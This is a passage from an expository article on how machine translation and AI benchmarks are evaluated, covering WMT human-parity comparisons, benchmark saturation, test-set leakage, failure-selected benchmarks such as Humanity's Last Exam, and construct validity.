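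This fits Freitag and colleagues' 2021 study, in which professionals valued human translations more than crowd workers did. But each group at WMT25 judged different languages, with references from different agencies, so we cannot use the table to separate the raters' taste from the quality of the translations. The organisers list only one rater each for Czech to German and English to Czech, so nobody can check that rater's taste against a second opinion.

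The extra Serbian evaluation tested one such preference. The translation researcher who re-rated 40 documents marked errors and also "rewards", which were passages that departed from the source's wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. Rewards made up about 4 percent of the words in the human translation and 3.5 percent in Gemini's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors, had the highest share, at 5.7 percent. The official ratings may have undervalued the human translation, but it was still clearly worse than Gemini's. At least in this small sample, machine translations were no longer always more literal than a person's.

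Trained raters have also preferred machines in some languages. *REBEAL* (2026) reports how the human references ranked in WMT's earlier MQM evaluations. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, the four references, spread over three language pairs, ranked second, sixth, eighth and ninth, and a machine came first in all three pairs. The share of reference segments in which raters had marked at least one error ranged from 18.6 to 86.7 percent, depending on the language pair. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, professionals who rated a sample of the 2024 translations also placed machines above the human reference for accuracy, though the overall ranking changed with the rating method.

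### The human translations at WMT26

In 2026, WMT changed the human standard by encouraging its translators to correct machine output instead of translating from scratch. *In the Blind*, by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, recalculates the results for 16 language pairs from the official ratings. Only six of these pairs had a human translation, so the ratings cannot show whether any machine matched a person on the other ten.

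Human translation from scratch had the highest average score of the 44 entries. Human correction of machine output came eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every segment counted equally, but second when every document did. Averaging by document gives speech much more weight because raters judged each spoken document as a single segment, while a software document could have dozens.

Human translators also had their largest advantage on speech, at least over PseudoRef, the team's own entry, which chose among translations by seven language models. On the segments that both had translated, PseudoRef scored 14.3 points below human translation from scratch for speech and 3.6 points below it for everything else. For software text, PseudoRef and human translation were indistinguishable. For speech, PseudoRef's models had worked from automatic transcripts and never saw the videos that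 the raters used to judge the translations.

Raters scored different entries on different texts, so people's first place in the overall average does not prove that they beat the best machines. The two can be compared indirectly through PseudoRef, which trailed human translation from scratch by 5.7 points on shared segments and trailed the average of six leading systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by 5.9. The best machines and the human translators may therefore have been close, but the two gaps come from different sets of texts and languages.

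Two of those six systems also complicate the choice of human standard. The programme that Machine Translate published describes Wayfinder as an "Agentic Ensemble-and-Postcheck System" and TRIVE as a "Tri-Fusion Verified Translation Agent". Systems that combine several drafts and check the result work more like a translation team than one person, so a reviewed human translation would be a fairer comparison.

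The human ratings also bear on a question that Kim and colleagues left open. Their LLM judge rated corrected machine output above human translation from scratch, while human raters ranked translation from scratch first. Although the two rankings cover different texts, the disagreement suggests that the judge underrated the freer choices of translators who had not started from machine output. An evaluator who relied on that judge could report that machines had surpassed human translators even though human raters still preferred the translators.

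### Premature in 2018, better supported by 2025

Re-examinations of Microsoft's translations showed that its claim was premature. But critics who expected better evaluations to keep showing a clear human lead were also wrong. About seven years later, machines scored as well as or better than working professionals in several language pairs, in evaluations that met most of the critics' demands.

English to Chinese is probably the strongest case. The raters were professional translators or linguists with experience evaluating machine translation, and ten machine entries scored higher than the human one. The raters often disagreed about individual translations, but each entry received 396 ratings.

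This supports a claim about ordinary agency work in that language pair, on the kinds of text in the test. It does not show that machines match a reviewed translation or the best of several translations. It also does not apply to Icelandic, where professional translators with 3 to 25 years' experience rated the human reference about 10 points above Gemini's translation.

### Human baselines for frontier models

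Developers of frontier models make similar comparisons when they report that a model beats "humans" or "experts" on a benchmark. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist covering how researchers design the comparison, recruit participants, run the test, and analyse and document the results. It concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably.

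The omissions matter for the same reasons as in translation. If a report gives only an average human score of 70 percent, a reader cannot tell whether the people were students paid by the question or specialists with a day for each task, or whether they had the same questions and tools as the model. A model that scores 75 percent might be better than the students and much worse than the specialists.

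Two 2026 results from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events, show how the conclusion depends on which people AI is compared with. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

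The results don't conflict, because the Cup ranked individual entrants and the other comparison ranked teams. Averaging several forecasts cancels some of the errors in them, so a team can be better than every one of its members. Suppose two events both happen. Forecaster A had given them probabilities of 90 and 40 percent, and forecaster B 40 and 90 percent. A common measure of error is the average squared distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens. Both forecasters get

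[(1 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.4)²] / 2 = 0.185.

Their average forecast is 65 percent for both events, with an error of 0.35², or about 0.12. A bot that forecasts 65 percent for both events beats A and B individually but only ties with their team.

The people also differed, since anyone could enter the Cup but the team consisted of professionals. The questions differed too, so even the same forecasters might have placed differently in the two events. The Cup is evidence that the best AI systems can beat the individuals who enter an open contest, and the team comparison is evidence that the best bots, combined, forecast about as well as ten professionals combined. Neither result shows that a single bot can match the professional team.

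As with Microsoft's tie, the actual difference could be larger in either direction. The trend is more informative. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points per question.

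## When test sets become too easy

Once machines translate about as well as working professionals, they make few mistakes on ordinary texts. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (Proietti, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the human ratings from WMT 2024, the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100 out of 100. The top English-to-Spanish systems made hardly any errors. A test is saturated when the leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Developers who keep using a saturated test can't tell whether their latest change helped.

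### How scores bunch together

Suppose one system fails half as often as another. On a 400-question test where they fail 20 and 40 percent of the questions, the gap is 20 points, more than six times its standard error. Later versions fail 2 and 4 percent of the same questions. The gap is then 2 points, about 1.7 standard errors, which is too small to be significant by the usual test. The better system still makes half as many errors, but 400 questions are too few to show it.

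Mistakes in the test also begin to matter. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, the better system loses 12 marks because of those wrong answers and only about 8 because of its own errors. A developer who looks into the lost marks will mostly find faults in the test.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language-model benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone can reach. If the top models are tied well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. Their index compares the best score, *s*<sub>1</sub>, with the fifth best, *s*<sub>5</sub>:

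*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>5</sub>)/SE and SE = √{[*s*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*<sub>5</sub>(1 − *s*<sub>5</sub>)]/√*n*}.

An index near 1 means that the differences between the five scores are within the noise. Where a textbook standard error would use the number of questions, *n*, the formula uses its square root, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. With 400 questions and scores of 0.95 and 0.93, the index is 0.93, but the textbook formula would give 0.24. Switching formulas barely changed the order of the benchmarks, but it moved 82 percent of them to a different one of the five saturation categories.

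By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more). Some of those may only be stagnant, because the index does not depend on how close scores are to the ceiling. Saturation affected 43 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger test sets were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but those with open-ended questions were no less saturated than those with multiple-choice questions.

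### Four explanations for a high score

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation can be good news, because the models may have mastered the task. But a high score can also come from easy texts, a scorer that misses the remaining errors, or a test that leaked into the training data. An evaluator can test each of these explanations.

| Why scores are near the top | What an evaluator should find |
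|---|---|
| Systems have mastered the task | Scores stay high on new and harder texts, even with expert raters |
| The sample is easy | The same system makes many more errors on harder texts |
| The scorer misses the remaining errors | Experts find serious errors in translations with high scores |
| The test leaked into training data | Scores fall on new texts of equal difficulty |

More than one explanation may apply to the same test, and each calls for a different fix. For example, harder texts do little to help a developer whose metric can't detect the errors those texts cause.

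### WMT24 and WMT26 compared

Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere, in their description of North Small Translate, say the best systems have mostly "solved" WMT24++ and that WMT26 is much harder. WMT24++ is a version of the 2024 test with English texts translated into 55 languages and dialects. To compare the difficulty of the 2024 and 2026 texts, the team had people mark errors in one strong system's translations of both. The table gives the percentage of segments with at least one major error.

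| Language | WMT24 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| Arabic | 19.7 | 34.9 |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2 | 34.9 |
| Japanese | 14.6 | 28.9 |
| Korean | 29.9 | 19.3 |
| Chinese | 14.4 | 18.1 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6 | 17.5 |
| French | 7.6 | 13.9 |
| Italian | 11.9 | 11.5 |
| Average | 15.8 | 24.0 |

The newer texts seem harder in most languages, though not in Korean or Italian. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the two evaluations took place in different months, with somewhat different raters and rating scales. The paper discloses that Kocmi helps organise the WMT task.

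A system that makes a major error in almost one segment in six still has plenty to improve, so "solved" is too strong a word for these results. It fits the automatic scores better, since the metric xCOMET put 14 systems within 5.2 points of each other on WMT24++. An LLM judge spread the same systems over 16.2 points on WMT26, but both the texts and the scorer had changed, so the comparison does not show how much of the bunching comes from easy texts. Kocmi and colleagues think the texts and the scorer both contribute, because xCOMET's bias toward certain words has more influence on the ranking when real errors are rare.

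### Choosing hard texts from the source alone

For WMT's 2025 test set, Kocmi and colleagues used news from February, social media posts from March and April, and an English story that appeared online in April. They took English news only from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than plain reports. For news, speech and social media, they then kept the texts that a program predicted would be hardest to translate.

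The program, Sentinel-src-25, is a newer version of the source-only sentinel that Perrella and colleagues had used to test metrics. It uses only the source text to predict the score a typical translation would get. The organisers scored each paragraph, averaged the scores for each document and kept those with the lowest averages. For speech, they started with about 2,700 videos per language, dropped 90 percent of the clips, checked the rest by hand and kept about a third of them.

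Proietti and colleagues tested such programs by comparing their predicted order of difficulty with human scores of each system's translations. The table gives the average Kendall correlation.

| Method of predicting difficulty | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Sentinel-src-24, the previous version | 0.182 |
| Translating with four models and scoring with XCOMET | 0.177 |
| Text length | 0.121 |
| GPT-4o, given the target language | 0.080 |
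| Rarity of the words | −0.040 |
| Best possible single order, from the human scores | 0.224 |

A correlation of 0.182 is weak. Without ties, it would mean that about 59 percent of pairs were in the right order. But even an order based on the human scores reached only 0.224, because different systems do badly on different texts and languages. A weak predictor can still make a test harder when it is used to pick a small part of a large collection.

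Choosing the hardest texts risks choosing odd ones. The most difficult English texts in the 2024 set included a football headline, "City get a nice easy draw at home", and a complaint about supermarket grammar that quoted someone else's complaint. The easiest included the single word "Washington". Proietti and colleagues found that all the methods they tested tended to select long texts. They found no sign that Sentinel tended to select texts full of mistakes, but people had already vetted the 2024 texts. The WMT25 organisers therefore checked their own selection for garbled passages.

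Selection can also favour some translators over others. Texts that were hard for one machine tended to be hard for other machines (correlations of 0.15 to 0.22), but less so for the human translator (0.11 to 0.14). A program that learned mostly from ratings of machine translations may therefore choose texts that are harder for machines than for people. If so, WMT25 was slightly unfair to the machines, and their wins over the human reference are more impressive.

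### Tests that leak into training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which may include published tests and their answers. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) searched their training text for two public test sets, including WMT 2023, and found about 10 percent of the examples in it. They removed those examples, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and then deliberately added WMT 2023 sentences to the training text of some versions.

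When the added text paired each source sentence with its translation, scores on the leaked test rose by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Human translations are good training material, so part of the rise could have been real improvement. The team therefore also tested the models on WMT 2024, which had not leaked. The gain on the leaked test was up to 26 points larger than the gain on WMT 2024, so most of that gain was memorisation.

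Adding only the source sentences, or only the translations, to the training data had small and inconsistent effects. WMT's new texts are therefore fairly safe even if the source has been online for a while, as long as nobody has published the new reference translations. WMT25's Japanese literary texts, for example, were stories from 1938 and 1942, but their Chinese translations were new.

The protection is weaker for test sets that contain the same sentences in many languages, such as FLORES, a popular test set that covers hundreds. *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* (2026) reports that models trained on leaked FLORES translations into one language also did moderately well at translating into it from other languages, mainly because they had memorised the target sentences.

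An evaluator who can't inspect a model's training data can change the test and see whether the score falls. In *Cultivar*, Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, places and events in 200 FLORES sentences with local ones for 27 combinations of language and place, keeping the sentence structure. GPT-5.5 wrote the new versions, and people who had lived in each place corrected them. The team then had 32 open models translate the original and new versions into English.

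Most models' scores changed by less than 2 BLEU points, but two models lost more than 8. Those two models may have memorised FLORES, or they may handle unfamiliar local names badly. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted words from the old reference that wrongly appeared in translations of the new sentence, because these are better evidence of memorisation than a drop in score. The rankings of the 32 models hardly changed, with correlations of at least 0.93 for every place, so the leaks had little effect on most comparisons.

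Keeping a test private can stop models from memorising it, but it can't keep an easy test from becoming saturated as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary texts can still distinguish between the best systems. They call a typical passage from WMT26 easy and describe most of the errors raters marked in it as matters of taste. Their Last Translation Benchmark, collected from May to September 2026, contains 3,456 inputs in 109 languages on which most leading models failed. About 95 percent of the inputs are short texts, and the rest include images, audio or video.

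A contributor submits an input with a correct human translation. The platform then shows how up to ten models translate it, and the contributor writes one or more verification rules that an acceptable translation must satisfy. An LLM judge checks every translation against each rule. The platform accepts the submission only if no more than two of the ten models pass all the rules and the human translation passes too. A second contributor who knows both languages then checks that the example is fair and the errors are serious. On average, contributors tried ten inputs before finding one that worked.

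One Italian input is "Come si dice formaggio in inglese?" Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which answers its own question. Under the rule, "formaggio" must stay in Italian. A judge given this rule only has to check one word, while a judge without it may overlook the problem for the same reason the translator did.

Zouhar and colleagues selected 911 of the text inputs for evaluation, partly because they were especially difficult. The table shows some of the results with Gemma 4, an open model, as the judge. Gemma checked the translations against the rules and, separately, graded them from 0 to 100 without seeing the rules. Human raters also scored a sample of the translations, first without the rules and then with them. An asterisk marks models whose translations contributors could see while writing their examples.

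| Translator | Passed all rules (%) | Judge without rules | People without rules | People with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99.1 | 78.3 | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro* | 43.7 | 83.4 | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol* | 34.5 | 87.3 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 84.8 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite* | 18.3 | 80.0 | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 18.0 | 80.2 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro* | 15.7 | 80.4 | – | – |
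| Claude Sonnet 4.5* | 8.4 | 77.5 | – | – |
| Google Translate* | 2.9 | 61.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 |

Without the rules, the judge scored GPT-5.6 Sol higher than the human translator by 9 points, although the model failed about two thirds of the examples. A developer who relied on that judge would have thought the test was nearly saturated.

The rules also produced a ranking closer to that of human raters. Twenty-two raters scored 317 examples, and their ranking of the translators had a correlation of 0.905 with the ranking from the rules, compared with 0.349 for judges without rules and 0.162 for standard metrics. The comparison covered only seven translators, one of them human. A correlation of 0.905 means the two rankings differed on just one of the 21 pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.7 Plus. That is good agreement, but most of the seven were far apart in quality, so they were not very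 hard to rank.

Raters gave the human translations the highest average even before they saw the rules, so the contributors hadn't simply written rules to suit their own wording. But the human lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 4 points to 23 once raters saw the rules. They may have overlooked serious errors at first, or the rules may have made them care about details they would otherwise have forgiven.

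Zouhar and colleagues also gave models the rules before they translated, and the average pass rate rose from 7.3 to 89.8 percent. When the models wrote their own rules first, it reached only 13.0 percent. The models could usually produce an acceptable translation once someone had pointed out the difficulty, although some rules come close to stating the answer.

### What choosing failures does to the score

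Zouhar and colleagues call their benchmark a "stress test" and warn that it does not estimate typical translation quality. The warning is necessary because the selection method guarantees low scores. If each example is kept only when at least eight of ten models fail it, those models can't average more than 20 percent, even if they translate 99 percent of ordinary sentences perfectly. On the 911 inputs, the ten models that contributors saw averaged 15 percent.

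Choosing test inputs because a model fails on them also makes comparisons unfair. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 10 percent of ordinary inputs, independently of each other. On a test made only of inputs the first model failed on, the first scores 0 percent and the second 90 percent. A new model may therefore appear much better than the models used to select the inputs, even if it is no better.

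Real models' errors are far from independent. Nineteen of the 29 models in the results weren't used to select the examples, but none of them scored above 21 percent. The benchmark evidently exposes weaknesses that many models share, such as trouble with idioms, slang and words with several meanings. It doesn't measure how often users run into them. Some examples are realistic, but others are puzzles, such as translating "Thr r nl 4 lft" into German without using any vowels.

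The pass rate also covers only the errors that the rules describe, so a translation can satisfy every rule and still contain a mistake that the contributor did not expect. The benchmark is most useful for finding errors to fix and checking whether a new model still makes them. Someone choosing a translator for product manuals would learn more from a random sample of those manuals.

### Humanity's Last Exam

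Phan, Gatti and colleagues had built a general test in much the same way for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Leading models were scoring above 90 percent on MMLU, so experts around the world wrote 2,500 harder questions in dozens of subjects, with short or multiple-choice answers. The organisers rejected any question that leading models answered correctly and had expert reviewers examine the rest. They published the questions but kept a separate private set to check whether later models had been fitted to the public ones.

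All the leading models had low accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam when it came out. Phan and colleagues describe this as a significant gap between models and human experts, but they had already removed the questions that models could answer. Part of any later rise in scores will come from testing models that weren't used to select the questions. Many different specialists wrote the questions, so a single expert might not be able to answer many of them either.

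The models were also badly overconfident. Their calibration errors, which measure the difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right, were above 70 percent. Selection inflates this number too. A model that is right nine times in ten when it claims 90 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated. But if a test keeps only the questions the model gets wrong, the same model looks very overconfident, because it claims 90 percent confidence and is never right.

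Rejecting questions that models answer correctly also tends to preserve mistakes in the answer key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 20 of them with wrong answers, and models solve 90 percent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 98 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2 to 17 percent unless reviewers catch them. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. If the same share of all the exam's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84 percent.

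Other difficult tests have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics* (2026) reports that experts found wrong solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks they examined. On corrected selections from these benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 percent of the problems at least once in four attempts. This measure is generous, since a model with an even chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt would score 94 percent. Still, if many of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, a test can be close to saturation even though its published scores look low.

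### Joining old and new tests

Akhtar and colleagues advise benchmark creators to decide in advance when they will revise or retire a test. But replacing a test interrupts the record of progress, because 60 percent on a new test can't be compared with 95 percent on the old one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale to get around this problem.

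A simple way to build such a scale is to give each model an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and to assume that the model's score is

1/(1 + exp[−*a*(*C* − *D*)]),

where *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A program looks for the values that best fit all the published scores. Models that took both an old and a new test connect the two, so models that took only one of them can also be placed on the scale.

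For example, let *a* be 1, and let an old test have difficulty 0 and a new one difficulty 4. If a model's ability rises from 3 to 4, its score on the old test goes from 95 to 98 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. On the new test, its score goes from 27 to 50 percent, though both changes reflect the same one-point gain on the ability scale.

The connection depends on accurate scores for the models that took both tests. If they all scored near 100 percent on the old one, small errors in those scores would cause large errors in their estimated abilities. Leaked tests make models look more able than they are, and tests built from known failures make the models used to find those failures look less able. A single number for ability is also only meaningful if models that do better on one kind of task do better on the others, and Cohere's results show that this can fail even within translation.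 DeepL's system scored 81.4 on WMT26 and Gemma 4 scored 79.5, but when the task was to use a prescribed list of terms, DeepL scored 47.8 and Gemma 92.1.

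## What a score measures

One average can hide very different abilities, as DeepL's results on WMT26 show. Before relying on an average, an evaluator needs to know what it measures. Psychologists faced this problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety. Such tests need what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

### How psychologists validate a test

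*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to validate a test when there is no fully trusted measure to compare it with. It calls the quality that the scores are assumed to reflect a construct. Researchers predict what else should be true of people who have more of that quality, and then test those predictions.

In their invented example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, the scores should also correlate with how tense students seem to their friends and with scores on other anxiety tests, and they do, at 0.45 and 0.68. If it measures ambition, the scores should correlate with career aims, but they barely do, so anxiety is the better interpretation. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie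 in the test, the other measure or the researchers' idea of the construct.

The same reasoning gives rough limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. Suppose evaluators define accuracy as independent of formality, but an accuracy metric has a correlation of 0.40 with formality. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so at least 0.40², or 16 percent, of the metric's reliable variation is unrelated to accuracy. If the metric also has a correlation of 0.60 with how well readers answer questions about the text, then by Cronbach and Meehl's method at least 36 percent of the variation reflects accuracy. The true share would then be between 36 and 84 percent. The lower limit is tentative, because clear style might raise both the metric's scores and the readers' success.

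A new measure can replace the one that first justified it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. Its readings then turned out to track melting points and gas pressure far more consistently than touch did, and touch stopped being the standard. Some learned metrics already agree with a set of human ratings better than a second rater does. To replace raters as the standard, a metric would also have to predict something else better than they do, such as what readers understand or how long editors take to correct a translation.

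Cronbach and Meehl also write that a test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both a pupil's score and their schoolwork, but a poor one if only the score improves. Shy-hunyuan-MT looks like the second case. It reached the top of WMT25's automatic ranking after training on metrics similar to those used in the ranking, but human raters ranked it lower.

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1994) objects to dividing validity into separate types that could substitute for one another, and calls for a unified account that also considers the social consequences of using a score. On this account, validity belongs to a particular use of a test. BLEU, for example, can be valid for comparing two versions of one system but invalid for comparing a rule-based system with a statistical one. An evaluator can draw on several kinds of evidence to judge each use.

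| Evidence | What it shows | Translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test items cover the quality | A test of medical translation includes dosage instructions and patient leaflets as well as journal articles |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other measures of the same quality | An accuracy metric ranks systems as experts do when they mark mistranslations |
| Discriminant | Scores agree less with measures of other qualities | The accuracy metric follows accuracy ratings more closely than fluency ratings |
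| Predictive | Scores forecast a later result | Editors spend less time correcting translations with better scores |

WMT's yearly comparison of metrics with human ratings mostly supplies convergent evidence. That alone is not enough to show that a metric measures translation quality, since even the sentinel metric that had no access to the source text agreed fairly well with the human ratings.

### Five kinds of translation quality

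"Translation quality" covers at least five qualities, and a translation can have any one of them without the others.

| Quality | Usual measure | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to a reference | BLEU, chrF | A missing "not" reverses the meaning |
| Absence of errors | MQM, ESA | A novel reads like a manual |
| Usefulness to a reader | Comprehension questions, reading time | Every sentence is clumsy |
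| Editing time saved | Minutes an editor needs | A serious error is easy to overlook |
| Literary effect | Readers' preferences and comments | The translator has changed details of the story |

Editing time depends on how hard a fault is to find and fix, while an MQM penalty depends on how badly it could mislead a reader. Restoring a missing "not" takes a second once an editor has noticed it, but the error carries a 5-point penalty. An awkward paragraph might take five minutes to rewrite but carry a penalty of 2 points. The time saved also depends on the editor, since in ALPAC's test only the slow translators gained.

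An evaluator can avoid some confusion by naming one quality and marking only that. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, did so for the ancient Greek physician Galen. They defined success as the accurate translation of his concepts and claims, and left style out. Specialists marked errors of terminology and meaning in 60 translations by three language models, and the team calculated

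score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical errors) / number of words.

In a passage of 200 words, one critical error lowers the score by 12.5 points. The models averaged 95.2 on a work of medical theory and 79.9 on a book of drug recipes that nobody had previously translated into English. Two recipe passages full of rare terms caused most of that gap, and the other recipe passages scored within 4 points of the theoretical work. None of the seven automatic metrics could distinguish between the good translations. A historian of medicine can use the scores to judge how far to trust the content, but they don't measure how well Galen reads in English.

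### Testing a translation with questions

For someone who reads a translation for information, a natural test is whether they can use it to answer questions about the text correctly. Researchers have tried such tests since at least 1993, and DARPA's evaluators used one. Most researchers later dropped the method because people had to write the questions and check the answers. Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) revived it in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* by automating both steps.

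In their method, TREQA, a language model writes questions in English about important content in the source or reference. A model then answers each question twice, once from the translation and once from the source or reference. A learned metric, LERC, scores the similarity of the two answers from 1 to 5. If *a*<sub>q</sub> is the answer to question *q* from the translation, *b*<sub>q</sub> the answer from the original or reference, and ρ LERC's score, the translation receives

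(1/*N*) Σ ρ(*a*<sub>q</sub>, *b*<sub>q</sub>)

over *N* questions. One question about the earlier budget sentence might be "Did the committee approve the new budget?" The output that left out "not" had a BLEU score of 0.67 but gives the wrong answer. The output in which the panel "rejected" the budget had a BLEU score of 0 but gives the right one.

Fernandes and colleagues checked the method against experts' preferences in 180 comparisons of machine-translated literary paragraphs. The ranges below cover three language models.

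| Evaluator, using a reference | Agreement with experts (percent) |
|---|---|
| chrF | 52.2 |
| XCOMET | 61.7 |
| COMET | 62.2 |
| TREQA, questions written without seeing the translations | 59.4–64.4 |
| TREQA, questions written after seeing them | 58.3–65.0 |

With 180 comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so TREQA and the learned metrics were roughly level. TREQA did well for a method not trained on translation ratings.

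On a second set, experts chose between human translations of novels and Google Translate's. For French novels, TREQA without a reference agreed with the experts in only 40 to 47 percent of cases, which is worse than guessing. The method may have failed, or its scores may reflect different qualities from the ones the experts judged. An expert can prefer the human translation for its style even when Google's keeps the facts needed to answer the questions. In that case, the result counts against TREQA as a measure of literary preference but not of comprehension. To validate it for comprehension, researchers would need to give the same questions to human readers.

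The method also introduces errors that a human reader would not. When the question-writing model saw the competing translations, it tended to copy its answers from whichever came first. Agreement with the experts rose sharply when the first translation was the better one and fell below chance when it was the worse one. Fernandes and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model answer the questions again from the reference.

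### High scores for fiction

At WMT25, the best systems scored higher on fiction than on any other kind of text in 11 of the 12 languages for which raters used ESA to judge translations from English. These four results from Kocmi and colleagues include the exception, Icelandic.

| From English into | Fiction | Speech | Social media | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 98.4 | 86.3 | 92.1 | 88.9 |
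| Chinese | 98.3 | 83.7 | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| Estonian | 96.8 | 71.0 | 88.9 | 83.0 |
| Icelandic | 87.4 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 88.4 |

The organisers noted that easier stories and raters who overlook an author's voice may explain part of this surprising result. The sample was also narrow, since all the English fiction came from two chapters of one amateur story on the website Archive of Our Own. Its sentences averaged about 11 words, compared with about 24 in the news articles. A score of 98 is good evidence that a system made few errors in that story, but weak evidence that it can translate novels.

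The small Serbian study at WMT25 shows how a ranking can change when raters also credit good passages. GPT-4.1 had errors in 8.3 percent of its words and GemTrans in 9.6 percent, so GPT-4.1 led on errors alone. When the researcher added credit for the share of words in exceptionally natural passages, GemTrans led 96.1 to 92.6.

Literary effect has to be tested separately. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had drafted, reviewed and revised the machine versions. Each book had two readers, who read about 8,000 words of it in both versions without knowing which was which. A day later they compared the same text in passages of about 300 words.

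| Measure | Human translation | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' choices between passages | 522 | 250 |
| LiTransProQA, an LLM judge for literary translation | 0.920 | 0.996 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 8.66 | 8.35 |
| CometKiwi | 0.722 | 0.760 |

All three automatic measures scored the machine translation higher, and their scores had a weak negative correlation with the readers' choices. One of the measures, LiTransProQA, was not independent, because the models had used a modified version of it to review their drafts. The team describes no such use of the other two.

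These metrics may still measure accuracy correctly, even though they evidently do not measure what readers enjoy. The readers never saw the originals, so they could not tell whether a pleasing sentence was faithful. A literary translator may also depart from the source for effect, and a metric that compares the translation with the source could count that as an error.

Readers' judgements of literary effect also depended on how they read. After the long excerpts, they preferred the human version in only 19 of 30 cases, which was not statistically significant. The two readers of each book agreed in only 6 of 15 cases. Readers rated the human translations significantly higher for smoothness and for acceptability as published books, but not for immersion or their wish to read on. They correctly identified the machine translation in only 17 of 30 cases, but in 28 they thought the version they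 preferred was the human one. Their guesses may have influenced their preferences, or the reverse.

In a smaller trial, five readers compared human and machine translations of two books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese, and chose the human version for 103 of 111 passages. This is consistent with the WMT organisers' suspicion that near-perfect scores for fiction don't reflect something readers care about, although the trial used different books and systems from WMT's.

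### What language-model benchmarks claim to measure

Claims about frontier models use words even broader than "quality", such as "reasoning" and "safety". In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers justify these claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024, for new benchmarks that test language models. Keywords and a screening model reduced the papers to 522. Then 29 experts chose 445 of them and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

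| Feature of the benchmark or its paper | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| Defines the quality it tests | 78.2 |
| Uses a contested definition (of those that give one) | 47.8 |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10 |
| Compares results with other benchmarks for similar qualities | 35.2 |
| Includes a human baseline | 32.4 |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0 |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |

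Benchmark developers often chose questions for convenience. In 12.3 percent of the benchmarks, all the items came from readily available material, and another 27 percent used some items from such material. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not show that a model can solve similar problems with harder arithmetic.

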